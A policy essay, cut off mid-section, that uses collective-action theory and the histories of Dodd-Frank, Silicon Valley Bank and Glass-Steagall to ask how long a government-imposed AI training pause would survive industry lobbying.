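# Industry lobbying and public concern during an AI pause: which would last longer?

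## Why a few firms can outlast a large public

An AI pause is a binding halt or limit on training or deploying artificial intelligence systems above some level of capability. Training means running a learning program over vast quantities of data, on thousands of specialized chips, to produce a new system. Deployment means putting that system to work, for customers or inside the company. People who want a pause fear that companies are building systems nobody can reliably control, and they want research and law to catch up first. A self-imposed pause is not binding, because the company can end it whenever it likes.

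No government has imposed an AI pause as of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US bills that would let the government block dangerous "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. The strongest bill, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation hold companies to limits on how fast their systems' capabilities grow. That comes close to legal authority for a pause, though most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

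The White House also has an accord with six companies. Its first deadlines concern auditors, board reviews and internal controls, not a halt, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Semafor called the accord nonbinding in a passage reprinted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) summarizes the essay announcing the delay, in which chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that only law could ensure wide compliance.

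A binding pause would badly hurt the few companies that develop frontier AI systems, the firms that sell them chips and data centers, and the investors in both. If the pause's advocates are right about the danger, everyone would benefit from a somewhat smaller chance of disaster. The companies have a concentrated interest, in which a few actors each gain or lose a lot, while the public has a diffuse interest, in which many people each gain or lose a little. Whether a pause would survive depends heavily on how these interests compete year after year.

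### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in a large group will not band together to pursue a common interest, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Most students of politics at the time assumed that they would. By his reasoning, persuading most people that a pause is wise would not be enough to make them act together to support it.

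Olson begins with collective goods, such as a tariff, national defense or a lower risk of catastrophe. Once one member of a group has such a good, nobody can feasibly keep it from the others. In a group of millions, one member's gift of money or time makes no noticeable difference, and she gets the good anyway if the others succeed, so she contributes nothing. Economists call this free riding, and a group whose members all reason this way has a collective action problem. Olson's favorite evidence is taxation. States can call on patriotism, a shared culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions.

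A small group can overcome the free-rider problem if one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. Let V be the good's value to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member comes out ahead by paying the full cost whenever F × V > C, or F > C/V. Olson called a group with at least one such member "privileged" and expected it to get the good, though in smaller amounts than would suit it best. The largest member tends to pay more than its share of the cost, and the smaller ones less.

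An "intermediate" group has no member willing to pay alone, but it is small enough for members to notice who has stopped paying. It needs some coordination to succeed, and may still fail. A "latent" group is so large that no member notices whether any other contributes. The citizens who would benefit from an AI pause fit this description almost perfectly.

Some latent groups do organize, which Olson attributes to selective incentives, meaning rewards that go only to contributors or punishments that fall only on those who refuse to contribute. His best example is the American Farm Bureau, whose members got priority access to technical advice from government-paid agents. Membership reached 466,000 in 1921. An agreement then restricted what the agents could do for the Bureau and its members, and by 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, even though the Bureau was winning farm legislation in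 Washington during those years. Olson concluded that farmers had joined for the advice and that the lobbying was a by-product. Farm incomes also collapsed toward the end of that period, so farmers may simply have stopped paying dues to save money, but the case does show that political success alone does little for recruitment.

Industries rarely need such devices because they contain few firms. Olson reports that 153 of 421 trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. But he argues that business is strong on matters peculiar to one industry and much weaker on questions that divide the whole nation. On those questions it faces organized labor and other large groups, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. A national argument over whether to pause AI at all would resemble the fights that business lost. A later dispute about how an agency should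 measure a model's capability would look far more like the ones it wins.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause costs each of five firms $20 billion a year and is worth $1,000 a year to each of 200 million adults. The public gains $200 billion a year and the firms lose $100 billion, so on these figures the pause should stay. Suppose also that spending $10 million on lobbying against the pause raises the chance of repeal by one percentage point, and that spending the same amount to defend the pause lowers that chance by one point.

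A firm that spends the $10 million gains one percent of $20 billion, or $200 million, which is $20 for each dollar spent. A citizen who gives $20 pays for one five-hundred-thousandth of that percentage point, so her return on a $1,000 stake is about two-thousandths of a cent.

In Olson's terms, one percentage point is worth $1 billion to the five firms together, so C/V is 0.01. Each firm's share F is 0.2, so any one of them would pay the full cost alone, which makes the group "privileged". The public as a whole would get a better return. A percentage point is worth $2 billion to it, so C/V is 0.005, and five cents from each adult would raise the $10 million and return $10 apiece. But each citizen's share is only one in 200 million, so nobody has a selfish reason to contribute.

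The firm's calculation also comes out the same every year of the pause, regardless of what is in the news or whether anyone at the company feels strongly about AI.

The example assumes that every dollar changes the odds by the same amount and that spending never hurts the cause. Real lobbying surely has diminishing returns, but the firm would keep spending until another $10 million bought only a twentieth of a percentage point. For citizens, a threshold is more likely. Twenty dollars may achieve nothing until somebody pools enough contributions to hire staff, and free riding blocks that pooling. Spending can also backfire. Olson notes that some observers regarded the support of the National Association of Manufacturers as the "kiss of death" for a cause.

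The other assumption, that nobody has any public spirit, matters far more. If a citizen counts the benefit to everyone and not just to herself, her $20 returns 0.00000002 of $200 billion, which is $4,000. She breaks even if she cares about each stranger's gain only one two-hundredth as much as her own, and plenty of people care more than that. Selfishness probably stops them less than ignorance of the odds, doubt that the money will do what the fundraiser promises, and competition from many other causes for which the same arithmetic holds. A single rich donor who valued the pause at more than $1 billion a year would also gain by paying for its defense alone.

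Olson conceded that his theory gives little insight into philanthropic and religious lobbies. In a footnote on utopian movements, he allowed that a minute share of an incalculably large benefit could outweigh what a member gives up. People who think AI may kill everyone are making that sort of calculation, though Olson did not expect utopian movements to grow very large. He also noticed that voting takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the return, so free riding does little to weaken the public's influence through voting.

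### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson explains which groups organize, and the political scientist James Q. Wilson asked what kind of political conflict follows. His *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) sorted policies by whether people see the costs and the benefits as concentrated or widely spread.

| Kind of politics | Costs | Benefits | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Diffuse | Concentrated | A licensing rule that keeps newcomers out of a trade |
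| Entrepreneurial | Concentrated | Diffuse | The US car safety law of 1966 |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Unions against employers over workplace rules |
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Social Security |

An AI pause appears to be a case of entrepreneurial politics. Legislatures pass such laws even though Olson's logic makes them look almost impossible. Wilson credited policy entrepreneurs, who speak for unorganized people and use a scandal or disaster to shame legislators into acting, as Ralph Nader did over unsafe cars. The trouble comes after the law passes, when the entrepreneur moves on and the new agency deals every day with the companies it regulates.

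But a pause can move between Wilson's categories, because they depend on how people perceive costs and benefits. If the companies convince voters that a pause means fewer jobs, slower medicine or a Chinese lead, the costs will seem diffuse too, and the politics will become majoritarian. If an organized group stood to gain a great deal, such as a union whose members fear replacement, the result would be interest-group politics, and the pause would have paid staff defending it. And if the leading AI companies themselves came out ahead, a pause would be client politics presented as serving the public. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has in effect made that accusation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report, he called Amodei's plan for a 60- to 90-day pause before a new model helps build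 the next one "regulatory capture".

### Stigler on why industries want regulation

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence causes rules to be made or enforced for its benefit rather than the public's. The idea comes mainly from the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article that made the idea famous. In that article, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A government can hand out subsidies, keep out new competitors, suppress rival products and fix prices, and an industry with enough political power will seek these favors, especially control over entry.

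Voters let it happen because informing themselves takes more effort than it is worth to them. A person who loses a few dollars a year to an oil import quota has no reason to study the quota. A legislator who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten determined opponents, and he cannot build a career on the scattered gratitude of people who mildly disliked those favors.

Stigler tried to test this with state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farms owned more of them and where average rail hauls were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations and to 14,000 if it served only one, a difference that is hard to explain as a way of protecting roads. In his other test, on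 when states began to license occupations, fewer than half the coefficients were statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

AI companies seem unlikely to seek a pause on frontier training. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's student and later his colleague, corrects Stigler's theory for such cases by separating the creation of a regulation from its operation, in an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Industries fought the consumer laws of the Progressive Era, the labor laws of the New Deal and the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s, but once the rules existed, the same industries usually took a prominent part in running them. Peltzman also notes that the United States deregulated transportation and securities brokerage in the late 1970s over strong industry resistance. Concentrated interests can therefore lose even when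 they are defending favorable rules already in force.

For an AI pause, the correction shifts attention to how the pause would be administered. Someone would have to decide how to measure capability, which research counts as training and who deserves an exemption, and the people who know most about all three work for the companies. Sacks's charge has a narrower basis. A cap could protect the leading firms if it stopped their rivals from catching up, and Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of control over entry. But a cap that also stops the leaders' own next model hurts them a great deal, and it would benefit them overall only if it were drafted unusually in their favor. Hashim and colleagues describe a SAFE AI Act with government evaluators inside the companies and liability for what their models do to third parties, which does not suggest such drafting.

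### How long public attention lasts

Stigler's voter is always ignorant, but "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes a more familiar pattern in which public attention rises and then fades. At first, only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public and makes people eager to solve it quickly. They gradually learn what the solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines as they grow discouraged or bored, or as another problem arrives. The issue then gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals. Downs was writing about how much an issue matters to voters (its salience), not which side they take. People can keep telling pollsters that they favor clean air long after they have stopped voting on it.

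He argued that only some issues follow this path, and that they share three features: most people do not suffer from the problem most of the time, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting enough in itself to stay in the news. AI risk strongly fits the first two, since a disaster that has not happened hurts nobody and a great many people like the products. The third is doubtful, because AI constantly generates striking news. Prevention adds another difficulty, because a pause that worked would cut off the alarming new systems, and with them the events that had kept people alarmed.

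Later researchers have accepted that public concern rises and falls, but have disputed the consequences. Riley Dunlap's reviews of American polling show environmental concern peaking around 1970, declining through the decade, and then rising in the 1980s to a new high by 1990, which was much more than an occasional revival. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood (1985) compared Gallup polls with the founding and reorganization of federal agencies, and found that government activity on an issue clustered around the peak of public interest and stayed elevated after interest had faded. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that short bursts of attention create institutions that then steer policy for decades. Downs had made a similar point himself, noting that programs founded at the height of concern usually persist and often do some good.

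Public attention does not need to last if it leaves something durable behind, but what it would leave is an open question. The record in financial regulation is discouraging. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, by the law professor John Coffee, describes a cycle in which a crisis brings reform and the better-organized side then regains its influence.

### The prediction

Together, these writers' arguments imply that after a government imposes an AI pause, public attention will fall, the companies will keep lobbying, and the rule will weaken through open repeal, waivers (official permission to do what the rule forbids), or redefinition that makes the same words cover less. This prediction can be tested against past restrictions. But none of these writers studied a ban on a whole industry's next product or dealt with a danger as large or as disputed as the one that advocates of a pause describe,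 so the prediction has less authority than their standing might suggest.

Public attention might last if accidents keep happening, or if people fund permanent organizations before their concern fades. A union, a foundation or a few rich donors could monitor the industry for the 200 million people who will not do it themselves. Voters would then need to act only when one of those groups warned them.

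Industry lobbying against a pause might weaken or split. Amodei is asking for legislation, and a company that expects to do well under a pause has reason to defend it against competitors that don't. Firms may also move their money and staff into whatever the rule still allows and lose interest in repeal. This would be a form of policy feedback, in which a policy changes who is organized and what they want. But lobbying could also grow stronger. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes regulation as a race against an industry whose political strength grows with its market, and a pause that came late or still allowed sales of existing systems would face a rich opponent.

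Companies can lobby hard while the public pays little attention and still fail to repeal a pause. In the United States, a repeal has to pass the House and the Senate and then win the president's signature or survive a veto. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, so 41 senators can usually stop one. These hurdles protect a statute's text much better than its effect, because an agency can grant exemptions or move a threshold without a vote of Congress. They also don't protect a pause with a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The pause's defenders would have to assemble a new majority by a date the companies had known from the start.

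## The Dodd-Frank Act and its easing in 2018

Coffee's cycle of crisis, reform and retreat comes from financial regulation. Its best-documented recent example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which had about as much public anger behind it as any restriction on an industry is likely to get. In 2008, losses on American mortgages bankrupted Lehman Brothers, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or "the Fed") lent the insurer AIG $85 billion to keep it from defaulting, and Congress set aside $700 billion to steady the financial system. Unemployment reached 10 percent and nearly nine million families lost their homes, according to Awrey and Judge in *Why Financial Regulation Keeps Falling Short*.

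President Barack Obama signed the act in July 2010. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets came under stricter supervision by the Fed. They had to keep more capital, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. They also had to undergo stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. The Volcker Rule barred banks from trading securities for their own profit. Section 956 required regulators to curb bonuses that encourage reckless risk-taking. The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to protect borrowers.

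### Writing the rules

Much of the act had little force until agencies wrote detailed rules. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec reports in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* that 148 of its provisions required rules and another 182 allowed them. Agencies had written 38 percent of the 398 necessary rules nearly three years after the signing, according to a 2013 opinion piece from Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

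Krawiec studied who tried to influence the Volcker Rule before the agencies published a draft. When regulators asked for comments in the fall of 2010, they received about 8,000 letters, a very large number for a technical rule. But 7,316 of them were copies of one form letter that three advocacy groups had organized. Another 515 came from individuals writing in their own words. These averaged 86 words, and one contained only the word "regulate". Most expressed anger at the banks, and few discussed how to define the forbidden trading. By comparison, the securities industry's main trade association sent 19,500 words of legal argument.

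The meetings were more lopsided. Financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for about 93 percent of the agencies' contacts about the rule between July 2010 and October 2011. JPMorgan Chase alone met the agencies about as often as the public interest groups did, according to a Jotwell review of Krawiec's article. The gap was smaller across the whole act. The Sunlight Foundation (2012), an open-government group, counted 1,298 meetings in two years between three agencies and the top 20 banks and banking associations, against 242 with groups that wanted reform.

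Lobbying records miss much of this work because US disclosure law exempts comment letters and many other contacts with agencies. Libgober and Carpenter estimate in *Lawyers as Lobbyists* that the people who lobbied on Dodd-Frank's rules without registering plausibly outnumbered registered lobbyists by more than 1.5 to 1. Their main example is Rodgin Cohen, a Wall Street lawyer who last registered as a lobbyist in 2004 but met Fed staff at least 19 times from 2010 through 2012.

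Attendance does not prove influence, and Krawiec makes no claim about influence. Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) studied it in a draft paper, *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, using all 264,709 public comments on the act's proposed rules. Wealthier organizations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to repeat their wording in the preambles that explain the final rules. Organizations with more members had no more success. Legal and technical skill explained a large share of wealthier organizations' advantage, while campaign donations explained little.

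A preamble can discuss a bank's argument at length and then reject it, so the measure probably overstates influence. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, an analysis of rules at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, supports that doubt. It found that the agency cited experts far more often than their effect on the final rules would predict. It also found that small investors' support no longer predicted whether a rule passed after accounting for the views of companies, large investors and experts. Carpenter and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of SEC rules by Steven Rashin, which found no link between a commenter's resources and its success. However, *Comments that Count* (2026) reports that public companies' letters on the SEC's corporate governance rules led to material changes in the companies' favor. Overall, the evidence points to an industry advantage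 at this stage, though nobody has measured its size well.

If an agency had to decide what counts as a frontier training run, an AI safety group would probably gain more from ten good engineers and lawyers than from a million members.

The act's rules on bankers' bonuses stalled without a vote. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, considers this the act's most important defeat, because he thinks bonuses drove much of the risk-taking behind the crisis. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses. In 2011 regulators proposed to delay part of bankers' bonuses, so that a bank could take the money back if a deal went bad. But after pressure from the banks, the draft let each bank's board decide which traders and other employees below the top executives could cause a serious loss, and so largely choose whom the rule covered. Regulators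 adopted neither that draft nor a new one in 2016, and the Trump administration shelved the project. Libgober and Carpenter noted in 2024 that the pay provisions were still not in force.

Obama's appointees were in charge for most of that time, and section 956 is still law. An AI pause could fail the same way if it took effect only after an agency had written the rules. Congress could instead stop training above a stated level on the day the law is signed and let it resume only under finished rules. Delay would then prolong the pause, so the companies would need the agency to finish the rules.

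### The repeal bill of 2017 and the law of 2018

Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress from January 2017. In June the House passed the Financial CHOICE Act, which would have repealed the Volcker Rule and much else, with no Democratic votes. It passed on the day James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump had fired, testified to the Senate. *Lost in the Trump chaos*, by the liberal press-monitoring group Media Matters, found scant coverage of the bill on the major news programs. The bill still failed, because it contained too much that Democrats would never accept. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Half a Loaf* (2018), few people ever gave it much chance in the Senate.

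Senator Mike Crapo, a Republican from Idaho, then offered a narrower bill. It had 26 cosponsors, half of them Democrats or an allied independent, according to ProPublica's *S.2155* page. The bill raised the threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks from it. It also exempted banks with less than $10 billion from the Volcker Rule. The Fed could still apply the stricter standards to particular banks above $100 billion.

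| Chamber and date | Republicans (for–against) | Democrats and allied independents (for–against) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, March 14, 2018 | 50–0 | 17–31 | 67–31 |
| House, May 22, 2018 | 225–1 | 33–158 | 258–159 |

The Senate figures come from NALC, the letter carriers' union, and the House figures from ProPublica's *House Vote 216*. The filibuster had left the CHOICE Act with no realistic chance of passing the Senate, but it could not stop a bill that a third of Senate Democrats supported.

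The lobbying campaign cost tens of millions of dollars and involved hundreds of lobbyists, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). Several Democrats who voted for the bill faced difficult elections in Republican states. American Express, with $181 billion in assets, was in the range that the bill would release from stricter rules, and it lobbied through a former Crapo aide, according to TYT Network's *Former Senior Crapo Staffer Lobbied Congress on Bank Bill* (2018). Other companies tried to add their own requests because the bill was one of the few that might pass. A bank lobbyist quoted in The Intercept's *Instead of Taking on Gun Control, Democrats Are Teaming With Republicans* described "a very aggressive effort" by Citigroup.

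The biggest banks gained little from their lobbying, though. Dexheimer (2018), in *Rare Loss for Wall Street in Senate's Reboot of Financial Rules*, reported that some were lobbying right up to the vote in the hope of salvaging something. They kept lobbying after they lost. By August, seven Republican senators had signed a letter seeking relief for some of the largest banks, according to The Intercept (2018).

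The public heard little about this. Media Matters' *Evening news shows barely noticed the Senate vote for deregulating banks* reports that evening television news barely covered the Senate vote, even though the Congressional Budget Office had said the bill would slightly raise the odds of another bailout. The Senate debated the bill three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida high school, and Senator Robert Menendez complained in the Congressional Record's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Bill* (2018) that it should have been debating guns.

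Yet public opinion does not seem to have turned in favor of the banks. According to an opinion piece from Common Dreams (2018), more than 80 percent of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans wanted tougher bank rules. If those figures are even roughly right, Congress passed the rollback against the wishes of most voters in both parties, who did not care enough about it to worry senators.

Barney Frank, the former congressman who championed the act and gave it his name, also played down the rollback. He had joined the board of Signature Bank in New York, and AlterNet found that the Washington Post, NPR and other outlets quoted him on the rollback without mentioning his board seat.

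### Coffee's cycle

Coffee explains this with Olson's theory. Investors are a latent group, and politicians find it worthwhile to organize them only in a crisis. The resulting legislation is then implemented half-heartedly and enforced weakly, and Congress finally erodes it. He calls the pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve" and traces it to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, an English stock market crash after which Parliament forbade companies to form without a royal charter.

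The time before a retreat varies widely. Parliament's ban lasted until the Industrial Revolution, when railroads needed to raise large sums. By Coffee's account, the American securities laws of the 1930s stayed largely intact for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank did so for only a few years. Because the theory allows for a retreat after five years or a hundred, it can't be used to predict how long a pause on AI would last. Coffee's reasons for the difference are more useful.

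Coffee argues that after the 1929 crash the public could easily identify the villains, and the new laws were clearly aimed at them. In 2008 the public hated bailouts but had no feelings about the asset level at which a bank should face closer supervision. The industry could also promise that looser rules would bring more loans and jobs, which people in both parties like. Even investors' usual representatives sometimes sided with the banks for that reason, so Coffee calls the prevention of financial crises a "political orphan".

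An AI pause would be easier to understand than a capital requirement, and the companies it stopped would be well known. But its limit would probably be a number, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a capability test. Most people would see raising that number as a technical change, like raising the bank threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018. The companies could also argue, as the banks did, that a looser limit would give people something they want.

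In 2018, Coffee saw much less reversal in Europe. The European Union had been slower both to adopt reforms after the crisis and to undo them. He thought its fragmentation explained both, because no party governs the whole EU and a lobbyist who wins over the French or German government must still win over Brussels. In the United States, he wrote, lobbyists need to win over only the president or the leaders of the dominant party. The defeat of the CHOICE Act shows that this claim is overstated, at least when the Senate minority stays united.

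He allowed that Europe might have been distracted by Brexit or might be going through the same cycle later. The second explanation now looks more likely than it did. In 2024 and again in 2025, the European Commission postponed new capital rules for banks' trading, pointing to delays in the United States. European caution seems to depend partly on what American regulators do. Such dependence would matter a great deal for an AI pause agreed on by several governments.

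Coffee's main remedy is a permanent watchdog that would publicly assess any change to the rules and might be able to delay it for up to a year. Its members would choose their own successors, and a levy on the industry would fund it. An AI pause could include such a body from the start. Coffee concedes that Congress could still abolish the watchdog, but he relies on its prestige to make that embarrassing.

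### Silicon Valley Bank

Coffee worried in particular about banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, which the 2018 law released from stricter oversight. Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before 2008, would have been in that range, and he thought stress tests might have exposed its problems in time. Less than five years after the law passed, three banks in that range failed within two months.

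Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many technology start-ups, was the first to fail, in March 2023. In 2015, when the bank had about $40 billion in assets and was approaching the old threshold, its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the Senate Banking Committee to raise the threshold to $250 billion, arguing that the bank's business was low-risk. Congress raised it to that amount in 2018, and the bank grew to about $209 billion in assets by the end of 2022.

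The 2018 law allowed the Fed to keep strict standards for a bank of that size, but the Fed loosened them in October 2019. Lael Brainard, an Obama appointee on its board, voted no and objected that the changes "go beyond what is required by law".

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and the next day regulators closed it. Signature Bank, whose board included Frank, failed that weekend. The government promised to protect all depositors at both banks, including those whose balances exceeded the insurance limit.

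Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review in April. He blamed the bank's managers and the Fed's supervisors, who had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to fix them. He wrote that the easing after 2018 and a push for less assertive supervision had made the supervisors' work harder. By the review's estimate, under the older liquidity rule the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and 17 percent short in February 2023.

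Defenders of the 2018 changes replied that the old rules would not have saved the bank. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, calculated that the bank would have passed the liquidity test. Michelle Bowman, a Trump appointee on the Fed's board, criticized the review as the work of one governor and wanted an independent one. The defenders had a point about the old rules, because the liquidity test was based on customers leaving over 30 days, and the Fed's stress tests in those years were based on a recession with low interest rates, while this bank's losses came from rising ones. The old rules would probably have made the bank's trouble visible sooner, but it is less certain that anyone would have acted on it, since supervisors already knew about much of it.

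The failures did not lead to a new round of reform. Media Matters' *SVB newspaper and cable coverage* found that 78 percent of the articles about the collapse in five newspapers, and 74 percent of the segments on two cable networks, did not mention bank regulation. Bills to restore the old threshold did not pass. In July 2023 the Fed and two other regulators proposed to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent overall. The banks fought the plan with television advertisements during football games, and in September 2024 Barr announced a version that cut the increase for the biggest banks to about 9 percent. Regulators had adopted neither version when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

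A new AI accident may not restore a pause that has started to weaken, because the public would have to connect the accident to the particular change in the rules. Few people connected the 2023 bank failures to the 2018 easing.

### Lobbying or changed minds

The political scientist Walter James offers a serious alternative to the capture explanation. For *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, he interviewed 17 officials and others and concluded that regulators' beliefs mattered more than lobbying. The regulators of 2010 thought that financial markets were unstable and wanted strict rules. Democrats in Congress and groups such as Americans for Financial Reform also pushed for strict rules. Banks lobbied as hard as ever but achieved less. An employee of the American Bankers Association told James that officials no longer went out for beer with people from the industry.

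Banks also warned that the new rules would reduce lending or drive business abroad. These warnings appealed to structural power, the influence businesses have because governments depend on their investment. According to James, regulators did not believe the warnings because independent studies had found small effects on lending, the biggest banks earned most of their profits in the United States, and American officials had persuaded other countries to adopt similar standards. AI companies would make the same kind of threats during a pause, and foreign agreement would matter even more because they depend less than banks do on local customers.

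The regulators' views then changed, starting before Trump's election. Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor in charge of bank supervision, questioned the burden on mid-sized banks as early as 2014. In July 2016 he said the Fed would ease some stress-testing demands on less complex banks. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, made similar arguments. Trump's appointees went much further, and Tarullo, who had left by then, criticized them for it.

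James's explanation fits the timing well. The number of news stories using the phrases "too big to fail" and "systemic risk" fell steadily after 2010 and returned to its pre-crisis level only around 2018, but the main banking rules stayed strict until 2017. He also points out that the SEC tightened its rules for investment funds from 2015, long after public interest peaked, which fading attention does not explain.

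But ideas and lobbying are hard to separate. Tarullo said that the Fed had reconsidered after talking with bankers, among others, and Carpenter and colleagues found that wealthy organizations win through skilled technical argument. The bonus rules are also a problem for James's argument, because regulators who wanted strict rules were in office for six years and never finished them. And beliefs at the Fed changed partly because voters elected Trump and senators confirmed his appointees.

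Regulators enforcing an AI pause could also change their minds in good faith. After several years without a disaster, the official in charge might reasonably wonder whether the limit was too strict, and the companies would have detailed evidence ready.

Another rival explanation is that the 2018 law corrected a mistake. Coffee himself thought $50 billion was probably too low a threshold, though he suspected $250 billion was too high. The legal scholar Roberta Romano has long argued that legislatures write bad financial laws in a panic, which would make some loosening afterward healthy. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat who voted for the 2018 law, said in a statement in the Augusta Free Press that it would help credit unions and small community banks while keeping larger banks under the rules he had helped to write.

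That statement reflected the interests of real constituents. Small banks and credit unions exist in nearly every congressional district, and NAFCU, a credit union association, said that its industry had campaigned for years. But small lenders did not need a threshold of $250 billion. Regional banks got that change in the same bill, and the small lenders gave it political cover.

AI companies have no obvious equivalent of the community bank, but they might point to university laboratories and start-ups if a badly drafted pause covered them by accident. They would have fewer such examples if the pause applied only to a few very large training runs from the beginning.

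### How much went, and how fast

| Restriction | What happened | Years after July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' right to nominate directors on a company's own ballot | A court struck down the SEC's rule after a business lobby sued | 1 |
| Bonus limits | Regulators never adopted a rule | Never in force |
| Stricter supervision from $50 billion | Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion | 8 |
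| Volcker Rule | It took effect in 2015; Congress exempted small banks in 2018 and regulators loosened the rest in 2019 | 8 to 9 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Congress cut its maximum funding by nearly half | 15 |
| Leverage limit on the biggest banks, a related rule from 2014 | Regulators lowered it | 15 |

The 2018 law "leaves most of the sprawling Obama-era statute in place", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in American Banker's *Bank dereg bill just the start; pushing retailers' button*. The eight largest American banks, which are the closest match to the handful of companies that an AI pause would bind, still faced stress tests and extra capital requirements. Their leverage limit, which caps how much they can borrow against their capital, stayed in place until November 2025, when regulators eased it in a rule that was due to take effect in April 2026.

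The consumer bureau's power has risen and fallen, depending mostly on who was president, although the banks wanted a weaker bureau throughout. In 2018 Coffee said it was in a "deep freeze" under a Trump appointee who had once called it a joke. It became active again under President Joe Biden, and the Supreme Court upheld its funding in 2024. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told the staff to stop nearly all work. The administration later tried to dismiss about 1,500 of some 1,700 employees, but lawsuits held up the dismissals. Congress cut the bureau's funding limit that July, and at the end of the year a federal judge rejected the administration's argument that the bureau could no longer lawfully draw money from the Fed.

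Congress made its first large change to Dodd-Frank eight years after the law was signed, and regulators eased the leverage limit on the biggest banks after fifteen. If an AI pause followed the same schedule, it might last long enough for a good deal of safety research. But Dodd-Frank let banks keep making money from nearly everything they already did. A pause would stop AI companies from building their next product, so they would have more reason to fight it than the banks had to fight Dodd-Frank.

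## The Glass-Steagall Act: a ban worn away by reinterpretation

The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 is a closer match for an AI pause than Dodd-Frank, because it barred banks from a business altogether. Its central ban remained law for 66 years, but during the last 12 the Federal Reserve let banks do more and more of what the ban was meant to stop.

Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment banks underwrite securities, which means they buy newly issued stocks and bonds and resell them to the public. In the 1920s the largest American banks did both, usually by putting the securities business in an affiliate, a separate company under the same ownership. After the crash of 1929, Senate investigators reported that affiliates had unloaded their own securities on unsuspecting depositors.

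Congress responded with four sections of a banking law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act*. Section 16 kept banks from underwriting most securities other than government bonds. Section 21 kept securities firms from taking deposits, and section 32 limited how far banks and securities firms could share directors and staff. Section 20 barred banks from having affiliates "engaged principally" in securities business. J.P. Morgan & Co. had to split into a bank, which kept the name, and a securities firm called Morgan Stanley.

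An early version of section 21 also contained the word "principally". Senator Robert Bulkley had it removed because some large investment houses did so many kinds of business that nobody could be sure which was the principal one. The word stayed in section 20. Senator Carter Glass, one of the law's sponsors, wanted to abolish affiliates entirely, but section 20 as passed allowed them some securities business without specifying how much.

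The banks lost little from the ban at first, because the big ones had already closed their securities affiliates by the time the law passed. The crash had ruined the business and the Senate investigation had disgraced it. That probably helped the law last. AI companies would be giving up a business while it was growing fast, so they would have good reason to look for loopholes like the word "principally" from the start of a pause.

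### From 5 percent to 25 percent

The banks' attitude changed in the 1970s. Inflation pushed market interest rates above the legal cap on what banks could pay depositors, and savers moved to money market funds, which securities firms offered without such a cap. These funds grew from $3 billion in 1977 to $235 billion in 1982, according to the law professor Arthur Wilmarth in *Was Glass-Steagall's Demise Inevitable and Unimportant?* (2018). Large companies also began to borrow by selling short-term notes, called commercial paper, directly to investors, and the banks wanted to underwrite those notes.

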